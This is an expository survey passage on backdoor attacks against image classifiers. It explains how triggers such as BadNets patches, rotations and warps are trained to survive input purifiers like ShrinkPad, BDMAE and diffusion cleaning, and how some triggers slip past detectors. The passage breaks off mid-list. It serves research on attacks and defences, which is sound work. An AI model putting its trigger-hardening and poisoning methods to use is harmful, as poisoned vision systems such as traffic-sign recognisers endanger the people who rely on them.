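# Backdoor triggers built to survive image transformations and generative purification

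## Backdoor attacks on image classifiers and the cleaning of inputs

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" or "horse". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights learned from labelled examples. A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in such a network. The classifier works about as well as an honestly trained one on ordinary pictures, but it returns the class the attacker wants when a picture carries a trigger, a mark the attacker chose beforehand. The trigger can be a small patch, a faint pattern over the whole picture, a slight warp, a shift in colour or an everyday object.

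*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) brought the attack to deep learning. It considers a user who pays an outside firm to train a network and then checks its accuracy on images the firm has never had. Gu and colleagues trained a detector of US traffic signs to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square roughly the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network labelled 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a clean network, so it would have passed the user's check. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

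Backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with adversarial examples and ordinary data poisoning. An adversarial example is a small perturbation that an attacker computes at test time to fool an untampered network, usually afresh for each image. Ordinary data poisoning corrupts the training set to lower overall accuracy, which the user will notice. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, point out that a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger freely and can reuse it on any input, while accuracy on clean inputs stays the same.

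A backdoor trigger works only if it is in the image when the classifier receives it, so a defender can try to clean every image first. A procedure that alters or regenerates inputs for this purpose is called a purifier.

### How training plants a backdoor

Write *G(x)* for the picture *x* with the trigger added, and *t* for the attacker's target class. The attacker takes some training pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is the true label, and replaces them with (*G(x)*, *t*). Training then looks for weights *w* that make the classifier *f* fit both groups at once:

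$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_w(x),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_w(G(x)),\,t\big)\Big]$$

Here *N* is the number of pictures in the training set and *L* is the loss, which grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The poisoning rate is the share of the *N* pictures that carry the trigger.

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small pictures, has 50,000 training pictures of 32×32 pixels, 5,000 for each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier trained on them to label every triggered picture "bird". The trigger is a black-and-white 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner, which covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker stamps the patch on 2,500 training pictures and labels them all "bird". If the attacker picks them at random, about 250 were already birds and about 2,250 now have a wrong label.

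A network that classified by shape alone would get those 2,250 pictures wrong. It can remove the error by developing a detector for the patch that pushes the output towards "bird". The detector does no harm on the other 47,500 pictures, because none of them has the patch. Gu and colleagues found signs of such detectors in their backdoored networks. Their digit classifier had filters in its first layer that responded to the trigger, and their traffic-sign network had groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

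A poisoning rate of 5% is more than the patch attack needs. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced that attack on CIFAR-10 with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set. Papers use quite different rates, which matters when comparing their results. *BaDExpert* (2023) uses 0.3% for its 3×3 patch, while *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) uses 5% for every attack on classifiers.

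An attacker who controls training can change the loss as well as poison the data. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes both methods with one formula, a weighted sum of the error on clean pictures, the failure rate of the backdoor and a penalty for a trigger that people or software could detect. An attacker who only poisons data sets the weight of the backdoor term through the number of poisoned pictures. One who controls training can choose that weight directly, add further terms, and optimise the trigger together with the network's parameters. Many of the triggers that still activate the backdoor after purification depend on this extra freedom.

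### The attacks that serve as test cases

Five attacks are common test cases in this literature. BadNets, named after the paper by Gu and colleagues, uses the fixed patch from the example above.

The Blended attack lays a second image faintly over the whole picture. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) compute the result as *αk* + (1 − *α*)*x*, where *x* is the original picture, *k* is the overlay (a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise in their tests), and *α* sets how strongly the overlay shows.

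The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues poisons only pictures that really belong to the target class, so there are no wrong labels to alert a human inspector. The attacker perturbs each picture slightly before stamping the trigger on it, which makes the picture harder for the network to recognise and leads the network to rely on the trigger instead. Without the perturbation the attack mostly fails. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. One version repeats the trigger patch in all four corners so that it stays in view when training flips or crops the pictures.

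WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp along a fixed, smooth field as its trigger, without adding a pattern to the image. The network is also trained on images with randomly disturbed warps, labelled with their true classes, because without them it learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and assigned 99.55% of images with the trigger warp to the target class.

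FTrojan, introduced by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, adds its trigger to the frequencies of an image. It represents each block of the image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, then strengthens one medium and one fine pattern in the colour channels, because the eye is less sensitive to colour than to brightness. This spreads a small change over the whole image. Across their datasets, the attack succeeded on 98.78% of triggered inputs on average and reduced clean accuracy by 0.56%.

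### What the attacker knows and can change

A poison-only attacker supplies only some of the training data, while the victim chooses, trains and runs the network. Getting the data in can be easy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders who place corrupted files on the web and wait for the bots that harvest training data. How much the attacker knows varies from paper to paper. Turner and colleagues mostly assume full knowledge of the architecture and training procedure. Chen and colleagues assume no knowledge of the model or the clean training data, and their attack still worked on face recognition. With a particular pair of purple sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned pictures in a training set of around 600,000 gave a success rate above 90%. The blended overlay needed 115 poisoned pictures to pass 80%.

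An attacker who supplies the model trains the classifier and hands it over finished. This attacker controls the data, the loss and the training schedule, and can discard unsuccessful runs. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), for example, trains 50 networks on CIFAR-10 for each attack and keeps the one with the widest gap between clean and triggered accuracy, provided that it still classifies at least 75% of test pictures correctly. The best BadNets network scored 81.2% on clean pictures, compared with 81.4% without an attack, and 10.1% on triggered ones, which is about what guessing among ten classes would give. Gu and colleagues still require the model to meet the user's accuracy target on data that the attacker does not have. Li and colleagues add that even this attacker does not control the inference pipeline, meaning the steps a picture goes through on its way to a prediction,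 so the user can put a purifier in front of the model.

That freedom is less useful if the attacker also controls the purifier. Many recent purifiers are large pre-trained networks, and a defender who downloads one depends on its supplier just as a user who downloads a classifier does. Yu and colleagues explicitly require the image-tagging model in their defence to be independently trained and free of the attack. The three standard scenarios of Li and colleagues don't cover an attacker who controls the purifier, because the defender controls the inference pipeline in all three.

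An attacker can know the purifier without controlling it. An adaptive attacker knows which defence the victim uses and designs the trigger against it. Both a poison-only attacker and one who supplies the model can be adaptive, though the model supplier has far more ways to use the knowledge.

### Three numbers for one defence

Let *P* be the purifier. Three rates describe how a backdoored classifier behaves behind it:

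- Benign accuracy (BA) is the share of clean test pictures for which *f*(*P*(*x*)) is the true label. Some papers call it clean accuracy.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered pictures from classes other than *t* for which *f*(*P*(*G*(*x*))) = *t*.
- Poisoned accuracy (PA) is the share of those same triggered pictures for which *f*(*P*(*G*(*x*))) is the true label.

The definition of ASR excludes test pictures from the target class because including them inflates the rate. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate over all test pictures. On CIFAR-10, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would then score 10%, because one test picture in ten belongs to the target class. Turner and colleagues leave the target class out.

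A triggered image from outside the target class cannot be classified as both the target class and its true class, so ASR and PA add up to at most 100%. The remainder is the share of images classified as a third class. The hypothetical figures below show why this remainder matters. They assume the bird backdoor described above, with the patch added to each of the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images that are not birds.

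| | BA | ASR | PA | Triggered pictures sent to a third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 93% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Purifier A | 90% | 6% | 87% | 7% |
| Purifier B | 34% | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| Purifier C | 89% | 6% | 24% | 70% |

The three purifiers have equally good ASR. Purifier A removes the patch's effect, and the classifier recognises nearly as many triggered pictures as clean ones. Purifier B stops the backdoor by blurring every picture until little is recognisable, so 5,670 of the 9,000 triggered pictures end up in some arbitrary wrong class. Purifier C's failure is harder to detect because BA stays high. It might leave clean pictures nearly alone but paint over a large area wherever it finds something odd, removing the horse along with the patch. An attacker who only wanted a wrong answer, which Gu and colleagues call an untargeted attack and count as a legitimate aim, would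 still succeed on 76% of the triggered pictures with purifier C.

A purifier that turned every picture plain grey would make the classifier return the same class every time. If that class were "cat", ASR would be zero and PA would be about 11%, the proportion of cats among the non-bird images.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, call the same measure robust accuracy and use the gap between ASR + PA and 100% to judge how well a defence recovers the true label. They found the gap smallest on CIFAR-10 and larger on datasets with more classes, up to Tiny ImageNet with 200, and attributed this to the number of classes. Part of the difference may simply reflect lower accuracy on clean pictures. One of their standard networks classifies 93.65% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but only 57.81% of those in Tiny ImageNet, so even a flawless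 purifier would leave a gap of about 40 points on the latter. It is therefore fairer to compare PA with BA on the same dataset. In practice, lowering ASR conflicts with raising PA, because stronger cleaning also damages the picture. *BDFirewall* (2025) describes PA and ASR as hard to balance for less visible triggers.

### The families of purifier

The purifiers in the literature fall into five families:

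- Flipping and shrinking: the defender mirrors the picture, or shrinks it and pads the border, so that a patch no longer sits where it sat in training.
- Compression: the defender saves the picture in a lossy format such as JPEG and opens it again, which discards fine detail.
- Autoencoder: a network that has learned to squeeze pictures into a short code and rebuild them passes on a rebuilt copy.
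- Masked autoencoder: a network that has learned to fill in missing regions repaints parts of the picture that the defender has covered.
- Diffusion: a network that has learned to turn noise into pictures restores an input that the defender first degrades with noise, blur or loss of colour.

The last three rely on an image prior, meaning what a generative model has learned about which pictures are likely. Most named defences belong to one of these families. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture and pads it. BDMAE looks for suspicious regions and restores them with a masked autoencoder. ZIP greyscales and blurs the picture, then repairs it with a pre-trained diffusion model. Yu and colleagues' SemPurify also blurs and restores the picture, but it guides the restoration with a description of the content that it extracts beforehand.

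Cleaning inputs is appealing because the defender needs little access to the model or knowledge of the attack. Other defences filter the training data, prune suspicious neurons, or retrain the network on clean examples. A company that pays for predictions through a supplier's interface can do none of these, because it has neither the data nor the weights. Yu and colleagues assume a defender who cannot see the parameters or the training set and does not know which inputs carry a trigger. Such a defender can still alter an image before submitting it, without knowing what the trigger looks like. Purification also allows the classifier to return a prediction where a detector would reject the input, which is useful if the image comes from the camera of a moving car.

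A drawback of purification is that it also processes every clean image, and a diffusion model adds computing time to each prediction. Abbasi and colleagues also note that an attacker can evade purification with a trigger that is robust to transformation.

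## What it means for a trigger to survive

A trigger that is robust to transformation still activates the backdoor after the defender has altered the picture. To put a number on this, let *T* be a transformation whose settings *θ* may be random, such as shrinking a picture by a few pixels and padding it back to size at a random position. Every purifier is a transformation in this sense. The survival rate of a trigger under *T* is its ASR behind *T*, taken over the random settings as well as the pictures:

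$$S_T=\Pr_{x,\theta}\big[f(T_\theta(G(x)))=t\ \big|\ y\neq t\big]$$

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, define transformation robustness as this rate and nothing more. On its own the rate can mislead. A purifier that turned every picture grey would give any trigger an *S_T* of 100% if the classifier happened to answer *t* for grey pictures. The definition therefore also needs BA behind the same transformation:

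$$A_T=\Pr_{x,\theta}\big[f(T_\theta(x))=y\big]$$

A trigger survives *T* to the degree that *S_T* is high while *A_T* stays close to the classifier's accuracy on untouched pictures.

An experiment by Li, Zhai and colleagues shows why the second condition matters. They added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures before classifying them. With weak noise (a standard deviation of 5 on the 0–255 pixel scale), the BadNets patch succeeded on 100% of triggered pictures, and clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.2%. With noise four times as strong, the patch still succeeded every time, but clean accuracy was only 36.4%. Nobody would deploy a defence with such low clean accuracy, so only the first result is useful evidence about the trigger.

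Whether a trigger survives depends on the trigger, the classifier and the transformation. PhysicalBA is a BadNets-style patch attack that adds simulated physical transformations to training. When Yu and colleagues tested it against ShrinkPad, the survival rate was 91.14% on CIFAR-10 and 3.04% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Clean accuracy after ShrinkPad was 91.45% on CIFAR-10 and 43.87% on GTSRB. The other backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers in that comparison fell to between 58% and 60% clean accuracy, so PhysicalBA's training had apparently taught the CIFAR-10 network, but not the GTSRB network, to handle shrunken images. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports a survival rate of 13.67% for the same attack and defence on CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and twice the poisoning rate. A claim that PhysicalBA survives ShrinkPad therefore means little without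 the dataset, the network, and the attack and defence settings.

When settings are drawn at random, a survival rate of 50% may mean either that half the triggered pictures always activate the backdoor or that every picture activates it on half the draws. In the second case, an attacker who can submit the same picture four times has only a 1 in 16 chance of failing every time.

### Three ways through a transformation

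Some transformations leave the trigger unchanged. Transforming the triggered picture then gives the same result as adding the trigger to the transformed picture, or *T*(*G*(*x*)) = *G*(*T*(*x*)), where *G* adds the trigger and *T* is the transformation. The label-consistent attack's four corner patches form a symmetrical pattern, so mirroring a triggered picture of a horse gives a mirrored horse with the same trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues found that mirroring hardly affected this attack, although it stopped the single corner patch. Colour changes can also leave a trigger unchanged, since a black-and-white patch has no hue to shift. In their tests, the strongest hue shift lowered clean accuracy to 88.5%, but the patch kept its 100% success rate.

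A trigger can also survive by moving with the picture. In *Poison Ink*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that older triggers are fragile because their patterns are unrelated to the picture beneath them. Their attack hides colour information along the picture's edges. If the defender shrinks the picture, the edges shrink too, and the trigger stays on them, where the network learned to detect it.

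A patch in one corner has neither property, since a flip moves it to the other corner. It can still survive if the classifier has learned what the patch looks like after the flip. The attacker transforms the poisoned training pictures at random, which changes the training objective from the previous section to

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}}L\big(f_w(x),y\big)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}}L\big(f_w(T_\theta(G(x))),t\big)\Big]$$

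Li, Zhai and colleagues approximate the average over *θ* by drawing one random setting for each poisoned picture. The attacker has to guess the family of transformations and the range of its settings, but doesn't need to know which setting the defender will draw.

This kind of training can accidentally produce a different backdoor. ShrinkPad leaves a black border, so if the attacker pads only the poisoned pictures, the network may learn to associate a black border with *t*. ASR behind ShrinkPad will then be high whether or not the patch survived. Li, Zhai and colleagues ruled this out by also transforming the clean training pictures when they tested their attack against defences. *A_T* would also reveal this backdoor, because the network would classify clean pictures with a border as *t*.

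An attacker can create that association on purpose and make a transformation the trigger. Rotation and translation are the best-documented examples, and some attacks use compression artefacts.

### BATT: a rotation as the trigger

In *BATT* (2022), Xu, Li and colleagues rotate the picture by a chosen angle or shift it by a chosen distance, so *G*(*x*) is the transformed picture with nothing added. The attacker can only poison the training data and knows nothing about the victim's network. In the main experiments, the trigger was a 16° counterclockwise rotation or a 6-pixel shift to the right, on pictures 32 pixels wide. They transformed 5% of the training pictures this way and gave them the target label.

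They also rotated each picture in the other 95% by a random angle between −10° and 10°, or shifted it by up to 3 pixels, and kept its true label. Training on these pictures makes the network ignore slight tilts and associate only the chosen transformation with *t*.

| | CIFAR-10 BA | CIFAR-10 ASR | GTSRB BA | GTSRB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.26% | – | 97.51% | – |
| Rotation by 16° | 90.35% | 99.70% | 97.32% | 99.97% |
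| Shift by 6 pixels | 91.74% | 99.66% | 96.77% | 99.92% |

The backdoor also responds to angles near the 16° trigger angle, which Xu and colleagues treat as a flaw to reduce. This helps an attacker who uses a physical sign, because the sign doesn't have to be tilted to the exact degree. In a small test with phone photographs of real traffic signs, the network labelled every sign at the trigger angle "speed limit 30" and classified the signs at other angles correctly. Very small trigger angles work badly because the poisoned pictures look almost the same as correctly labelled ones.

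Xu and colleagues did not test any defence that alters inputs. Chen, Shao and colleagues tested six existing ones, and the trigger survived the three that work without first reconstructing it. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100% against ShrinkPad and BDMAE and 98.89% against ZIP, with clean accuracies of 86.13%, 91.71% and 82.27% respectively. Success rates were almost identical on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The trigger survived because these defences try to return the same object in the same pose. ZIP, for example, blurs a leaning horse and restores a sharp horse that still leans. A leaning horse is also a plausible picture, so an image prior is unlikely to straighten it.

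When the trigger is a 16° rotation and a defender rotates the inputs by *φ* degrees, triggered images end up at 16 + *φ* degrees and clean images at *φ* degrees. Random rotations of up to 20° would therefore remove the trigger from many images, but would also add it to any clean image rotated by about 16°. Turning every object upright would avoid this problem, if the defender could tell which way was up.

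Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BTI-DBF did much better against BATT. Each defence used the classifier to reconstruct a likely trigger, then trained a network to remove it from inputs. They cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 5.88%, 0.87% and 4.80% respectively. Clean accuracy fell from 92.48% to 72.28% with Neural Cleanse and 74.99% with UNICORN, but only to 89.89% with BTI-DBF. However, on the ImageNet subset the attack still succeeded 41.86% of the time against UNICORN, and on CIFAR-10 it succeeded 98.73% of the time against BTI-DBF when the classifier was a vision transformer, a different kind of network.

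REFINE, a defence from Chen, Shao and colleagues, cut BATT's success on CIFAR-10 to 1.21% with a clean accuracy of 90.54%. Instead of trying to preserve the picture, a trained network redraws each input so thoroughly that the backdoored classifier assigns it to a different, prearranged class, and a lookup table translates that class back. Without the lookup table, 72.46% of BATT's triggered pictures still reached the target class. REFINE requires more from the defender than an ordinary purifier does, because it needs unlabelled pictures like the training data and either the classifier's weights or a copy trained to imitate it.

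At about the same time, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed a rotation attack in *Just Rotate it*. About four mislabelled stop signs among 39,211 GTSRB training pictures, each rotated by 45°, were enough to make the network misread 69.25% of stop signs at that angle as "speed limit 20". They also found that a network could learn the black triangles that software usually adds to fill the corners of a rotated picture, instead of the rotation itself. To prevent this, they cropped their rotated pictures from larger originals so that no triangles appeared.

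### Invisibility, detection and augmentation

Zhang and colleagues list survival and invisibility as separate requirements. Invisibility concerns what a person can see, and survival concerns what the network can still detect after a transformation. WaNet's warp is hard for people to see, but that did not determine whether it survived. In CIFAR-10 tests by Chen, Shao and colleagues, its attack success rate was 99.92% against the BDMAE defense and 7.58% against ZIP. BATT's tilt is easy to see, and it survived both defenses.

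Surviving a transformation can also expose a trigger to a detector, which flags suspicious inputs without changing them. The detector in *SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies all pixel values and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. Triggered images tend to keep the target label, so the detector can use the trigger's robustness to identify them.

TeCo, introduced by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, detects triggered inputs by measuring how unevenly they resist different corruptions. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at five increasing levels of severity. For each kind, it records the level at which the predicted label first changes, or 6 if it never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these levels, and a high score marks the input as triggered. With only four corruptions,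 for example, a clean picture might give 3, 3, 4 and 3, a standard deviation of 0.43. A trigger that resists two of the corruptions but fails quickly under the other two might give 6, 6, 1 and 2, a standard deviation of 2.28.

By this formula, a trigger that survived every corruption at every level would score 6 on each one, so the standard deviation would be zero and TeCo would pass it as clean. SCALE-UP would be more likely to catch it. A trigger that failed at the same mild severity as the object's own features would also get past TeCo, but a purifier could easily destroy it.

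Many victims augment their training pictures by rotating, flipping or cropping them at random to improve accuracy, without suspecting a backdoor. Surviving augmentation is different from surviving a purifier. Augmentation changes the classifier *f*, while a purifier changes the input to a fixed classifier. Augmentation can even help the attacker, because the victim also transforms the poisoned pictures, which trains the network to recognize the transformed trigger.

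Wu, Wang and colleagues tested backdoors triggered by rotating the image, using GTSRB and augmenting the training data with random rotations of up to 45° either way. For a 30° trigger, augmentation cut success at 30° from 79.54% to 0.56%, but the range of angles where the attack succeeded at least half the time moved from 25–45° to 65–80°. This is probably because augmentation spreads the poisoned signs over −15° to 75° and the far more numerous clean signs over −45° to 45°. Only poisoned signs are rotated beyond 45°, so the network still associates those angles with the target class. A 90° trigger lies outside the clean range. Its success at 90° fell only from 80.54% to 73.61%, and its working range widened from 75–110° to 60–135°.

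### Hard cases

A transformation may weaken a trigger without disabling it. In tests by Chen, Shao and colleagues, ShrinkPad reduced WaNet's success on CIFAR-10 from 99.97% to 34.79%, with clean accuracy at 84.45%. This counts as partial survival under the definition, since the attack still works about one time in three. Comparisons between triggers should also account for their original success rates. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that cleaning with DataElixir, a diffusion-based method, cut its trigger's success from 98.27% to 78.28% on one dataset and from 72.44% to 51.20% on another. Both losses are about 20 points, but the attack kept 80% of its original success on the first dataset and 71% on the second.

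A weakened trigger can still work because the transformation also weakens the features of the object. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score. The trigger raises the score of *t*, and the object raises the score of its true class. If the transformation reduces both effects, *t* can still have the highest score. The noise tests by Li, Zhai and colleagues fit this account. As the noise grew, clean accuracy of the network with the label-consistent backdoor fell from 90.9% to 44.6%, while the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 98.7% to 99.6%.

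Other purifiers destroy the object along with the trigger. In tests by Yu and colleagues, ShrinkPad held the BadNets patch on GTSRB to a success rate of 3.30%, but the classifier recognised only 41.84% of clean signs and 41.78% of triggered ones. Accuracy on clean signs was much higher with DataElixir, at 94.38%, because it leaves inputs alone unless it identifies them as poisoned. DataElixir also cut the attack's success rate to 2.49%, but the classifier recognised only 41.73% of triggered signs. This is the same pattern as the hypothetical purifier C in the previous section.

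*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) warns of a related error in searching for triggers. If blanking out a region changes the label, the region may have held a trigger or the part of the object that the classifier needed.

Chen, Shao and colleagues argue that this conflict is built into purification without knowledge of the trigger, as long as the classifier's classes keep their meaning. They prove the bound

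$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(T(x))\rVert_2\ \le\ 2\alpha\sqrt{K}\;W_1(\mu,\tilde\mu)$$

where *f* now stands for the classifier's class probabilities, *K* is the number of classes, and *μ* and *μ̃* are the distributions of the network's internal features before and after *T*. *W*₁ is the average distance by which one distribution must move to become the other, and *α* is a constant that grows when the transformed picture depends closely on the original. Applied to triggered pictures, the bound means that a purifier which barely moves their features cannot change their labels much. That is a sound reason to distrust gentle purifiers. It does not prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, because a purifier could in principle move the features of triggered pictures a long way and leave those of clean pictures where they were.

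In the last case, the purified picture looks clean to a person but still activates the backdoor. This counts as survival because the definition depends on the classifier's output. Yu and colleagues scored the similarity between pictures before and after purification, with 1 meaning identical. BDMAE scored 0.99 on pictures carrying WaNet's warp, the best result in that comparison, but the attack still succeeded 57.27% of the time on CIFAR-10. When BDMAE fails to locate the trigger, it returns the poisoned picture almost unchanged, which gives it a high similarity score.

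Part of a trigger can also remain visible in an image without activating the backdoor. *Beyond Small Patches* notes that when a trigger consists of several scattered parts, removing some of them can be enough to change the predicted label.

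## Triggers trained under spatial and physical transformations

Moving a trigger is the simplest way to disable it. Most early backdoor attacks used a static trigger, with the same appearance and position in every poisoned training image and attacked test image. In the 2020 preprint that defined transformation robustness, Li, Zhai and colleagues measured how much these attacks depend on a static trigger. Their 2021 workshop paper, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, gives a shorter account of the same work.

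### A patch three pixels out of place

Li and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10, with a 3×3 black-and-grey patch in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images. At test time, the attack succeeded every time when the patch was in its original position, but less than half the time when they moved it two or three pixels.

They then left the patch in the corner and changed the brightness of its grey pixels, which were 128 on the 0–255 scale during training. ASR fell sharply as these pixels got darker but hardly changed as they got brighter.

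A convolutional network can become sensitive to a trigger's position even though it applies the same filters all over a picture. If every poisoned training picture has its patch in the bottom right corner, "this pattern in the bottom right corner" predicts the target class exactly as well as "this pattern anywhere", so training doesn't favor the more general rule.

### Flip and ShrinkPad

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still displace it by moving the whole picture. Li and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. Flip mirrors the picture left to right, and ShrinkPad shrinks it and pads it back to its original size. ShrinkPad-4 shrinks a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture to 28 pixels, which leaves 25 possible positions in the frame. The patch still touches the bottom right corner in only one of them. Shrinking also blurs the patch and reduces it to about 2.6 pixels across. ShrinkPad-2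 allows nine positions and never moves the patch more than two pixels horizontally or vertically.

On VGG-19, Flip cut the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 1.1%, ShrinkPad-4 cut it to 1.6%, and ShrinkPad-2 cut it only to 22.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.0% with Flip and to 87.6% with ShrinkPad-4. An autoencoder that rebuilt each image did worse than Flip and ShrinkPad-4 on both measures, with an ASR of 2.1% and a clean accuracy of 86.4%.

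Both defences take almost no computing time, whereas Neural Cleanse needed about 80,000 seconds (22 hours) on ResNet-34. Moving the image also worked when Li and colleagues used a faint trigger pattern that covered all of it. ShrinkPad-4 held the attack success rate to 12.4% on VGG-19, while Neural Cleanse left it at 100%.

Flip did not weaken the label-consistent attack, whose trigger is symmetrical. The ASR was 95.6% without a defence and 95.7% with Flip. ShrinkPad-4 reduced it to 3.7%.

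### Training on moved patches

The attacker's answer is to move the patch during training as well. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know which transformation the defender will choose, and so picks several common ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ. Each *T*ₖ has a range of allowed settings:

$$\Theta_k=\{\theta:\ \mathrm{dist}_k(\theta,I)\le\epsilon_k\}$$

Here *I* is the setting that leaves the picture unchanged, dist measures how far a setting is from *I*, and *ε*ₖ is the largest change the attacker prepares for. The objective is the same average as in the previous section, taken over every combination of settings. The attacker draws a new combination each time a poisoned picture comes up in training.

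In their experiments, *T* was a random flip followed by a random ShrinkPad of up to four pixels. If the shrinkage is a whole number of pixels, there are 55 possible placements, each mirrored or not, which makes 110 layouts. Computing the average exactly would require 110 copies of every poisoned picture on every pass through the data. Drawing one random layout per picture on each pass adds almost no computation and approaches the same average over many passes.

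Averaging over transformations comes from work on adversarial examples. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) called it expectation over transformation. The method samples transformations at each optimisation step so that the image still fools a classifier when the angle or viewpoint changes. It optimises the image against a fixed classifier, whereas the backdoor version trains the classifier to respond to a fixed trigger. This is easier for the attacker because a network can learn to recognise almost any pattern.

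The table shows ASR on VGG-19, with a plus sign for each attack trained in this way.

| | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| BadNets+ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended+ | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Label-consistent | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Label-consistent+ | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

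BadNets+ also scored 100% in every column on ResNet-34. All the triggers are small patches. Even the "Blended" one is the BadNets square at 20% opacity rather than an overlay on the whole picture, so the results don't show that the same training would work for a full-size overlay or a warp. Li and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the hardened networks.

Chen, Shao and colleagues report some of the missing figures for PhysicalBA, the name later papers use for the hardened patch. On CIFAR-10, their PhysicalBA network classified 93.77% of clean pictures correctly without a defence and 90.07% with ShrinkPad. The clean accuracy of their ordinary BadNets network fell from 91.24% to 84.51%. Hardening therefore seems not to have reduced clean accuracy.

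### What the network learns instead

When the trigger patch appears at many positions and several sizes during training, a network that relies on the image's bottom right edge to detect it fails on most poisoned images. The network can lower the loss only by responding to the patch itself, wherever it appears.

Li and colleagues first checked this with saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score of the predicted class. In the ordinary backdoored network, the map for a triggered picture was concentrated on the patch, but it moved to the outline of the object after ShrinkPad-4. In the hardened network, it was concentrated on the patch both before and after ShrinkPad-4.

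They also used 100 test pictures to trace which channels in each layer contributed most to a prediction. In the ordinary network, the top channels for a triggered picture after ShrinkPad were much the same as those for a clean picture. In the hardened network, they were much the same as those for a triggered picture without ShrinkPad. Both checks agree with the ASR figures, though they cover one kind of patch on one small dataset.

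### The price in poisoned pictures and control

Hardening lowered the ASR of the label-consistent attack in the table from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19 with no defence. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of poisoned images. The attack poisoned a quarter of one class, or 1,250 images, whereas BadNets+ poisoned 25% of the training set, or about 12,500 images, and Blended+ poisoned 20%.

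If all shrinkages from zero to four pixels are equally likely, and so are all positions for a given shrinkage, each of the rarest of the 110 layouts appears on about 50 of BadNets+'s poisoned pictures per pass, but on only five of the label-consistent attack's. A wider range of transformations leaves even fewer examples of each layout. When Li and colleagues increased the maximum shrinkage in training, the undefended ASR of the label-consistent attack kept falling, while those of BadNets+ and Blended+ barely changed.

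The method also requires control over training, because a new random transformation must be drawn inside the training loop each time an image comes up. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), an open-source toolbox of attacks and defences, accordingly lists PhysicalBA as "training-controlled" and BadNets as "poison-only".

A poison-only attacker can still transform each poisoned picture once before handing it over, so that the variation comes from having many pictures instead of transforming each one repeatedly during training. The victim's own augmentation may add more variation. Li and colleagues applied the usual random crops to their CIFAR-10 pictures before they stamped the static patch, so the patch never moved during training. A victim who crops pictures that already carry the patch probably ends up with a more robust backdoor than the static one in the table, though a crop can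 also cut off a corner patch.

### In front of a camera

A printed or worn trigger goes through similar changes even when no defender transforms the image, because its position and size in a photograph vary with the camera's distance and angle. Li and colleagues argued that training under shrinking and shifting should help here too. They printed some triggered CIFAR-10 pictures and photographed them from near and far. BadNets+ classified every photograph they show as "deer", the target class, while the ordinary BadNets network gave the true labels. BadNets+ also classified photographs of unrelated pictures as "deer" when the patch was on them. The paper shows only a handful of photographs and reports no success rate.

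Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, ran a larger test on face recognition. Their method is PTB, short for physical transformations for backdoors. It puts each poisoned photograph through five changes during training:

- scaling by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, to imitate distance
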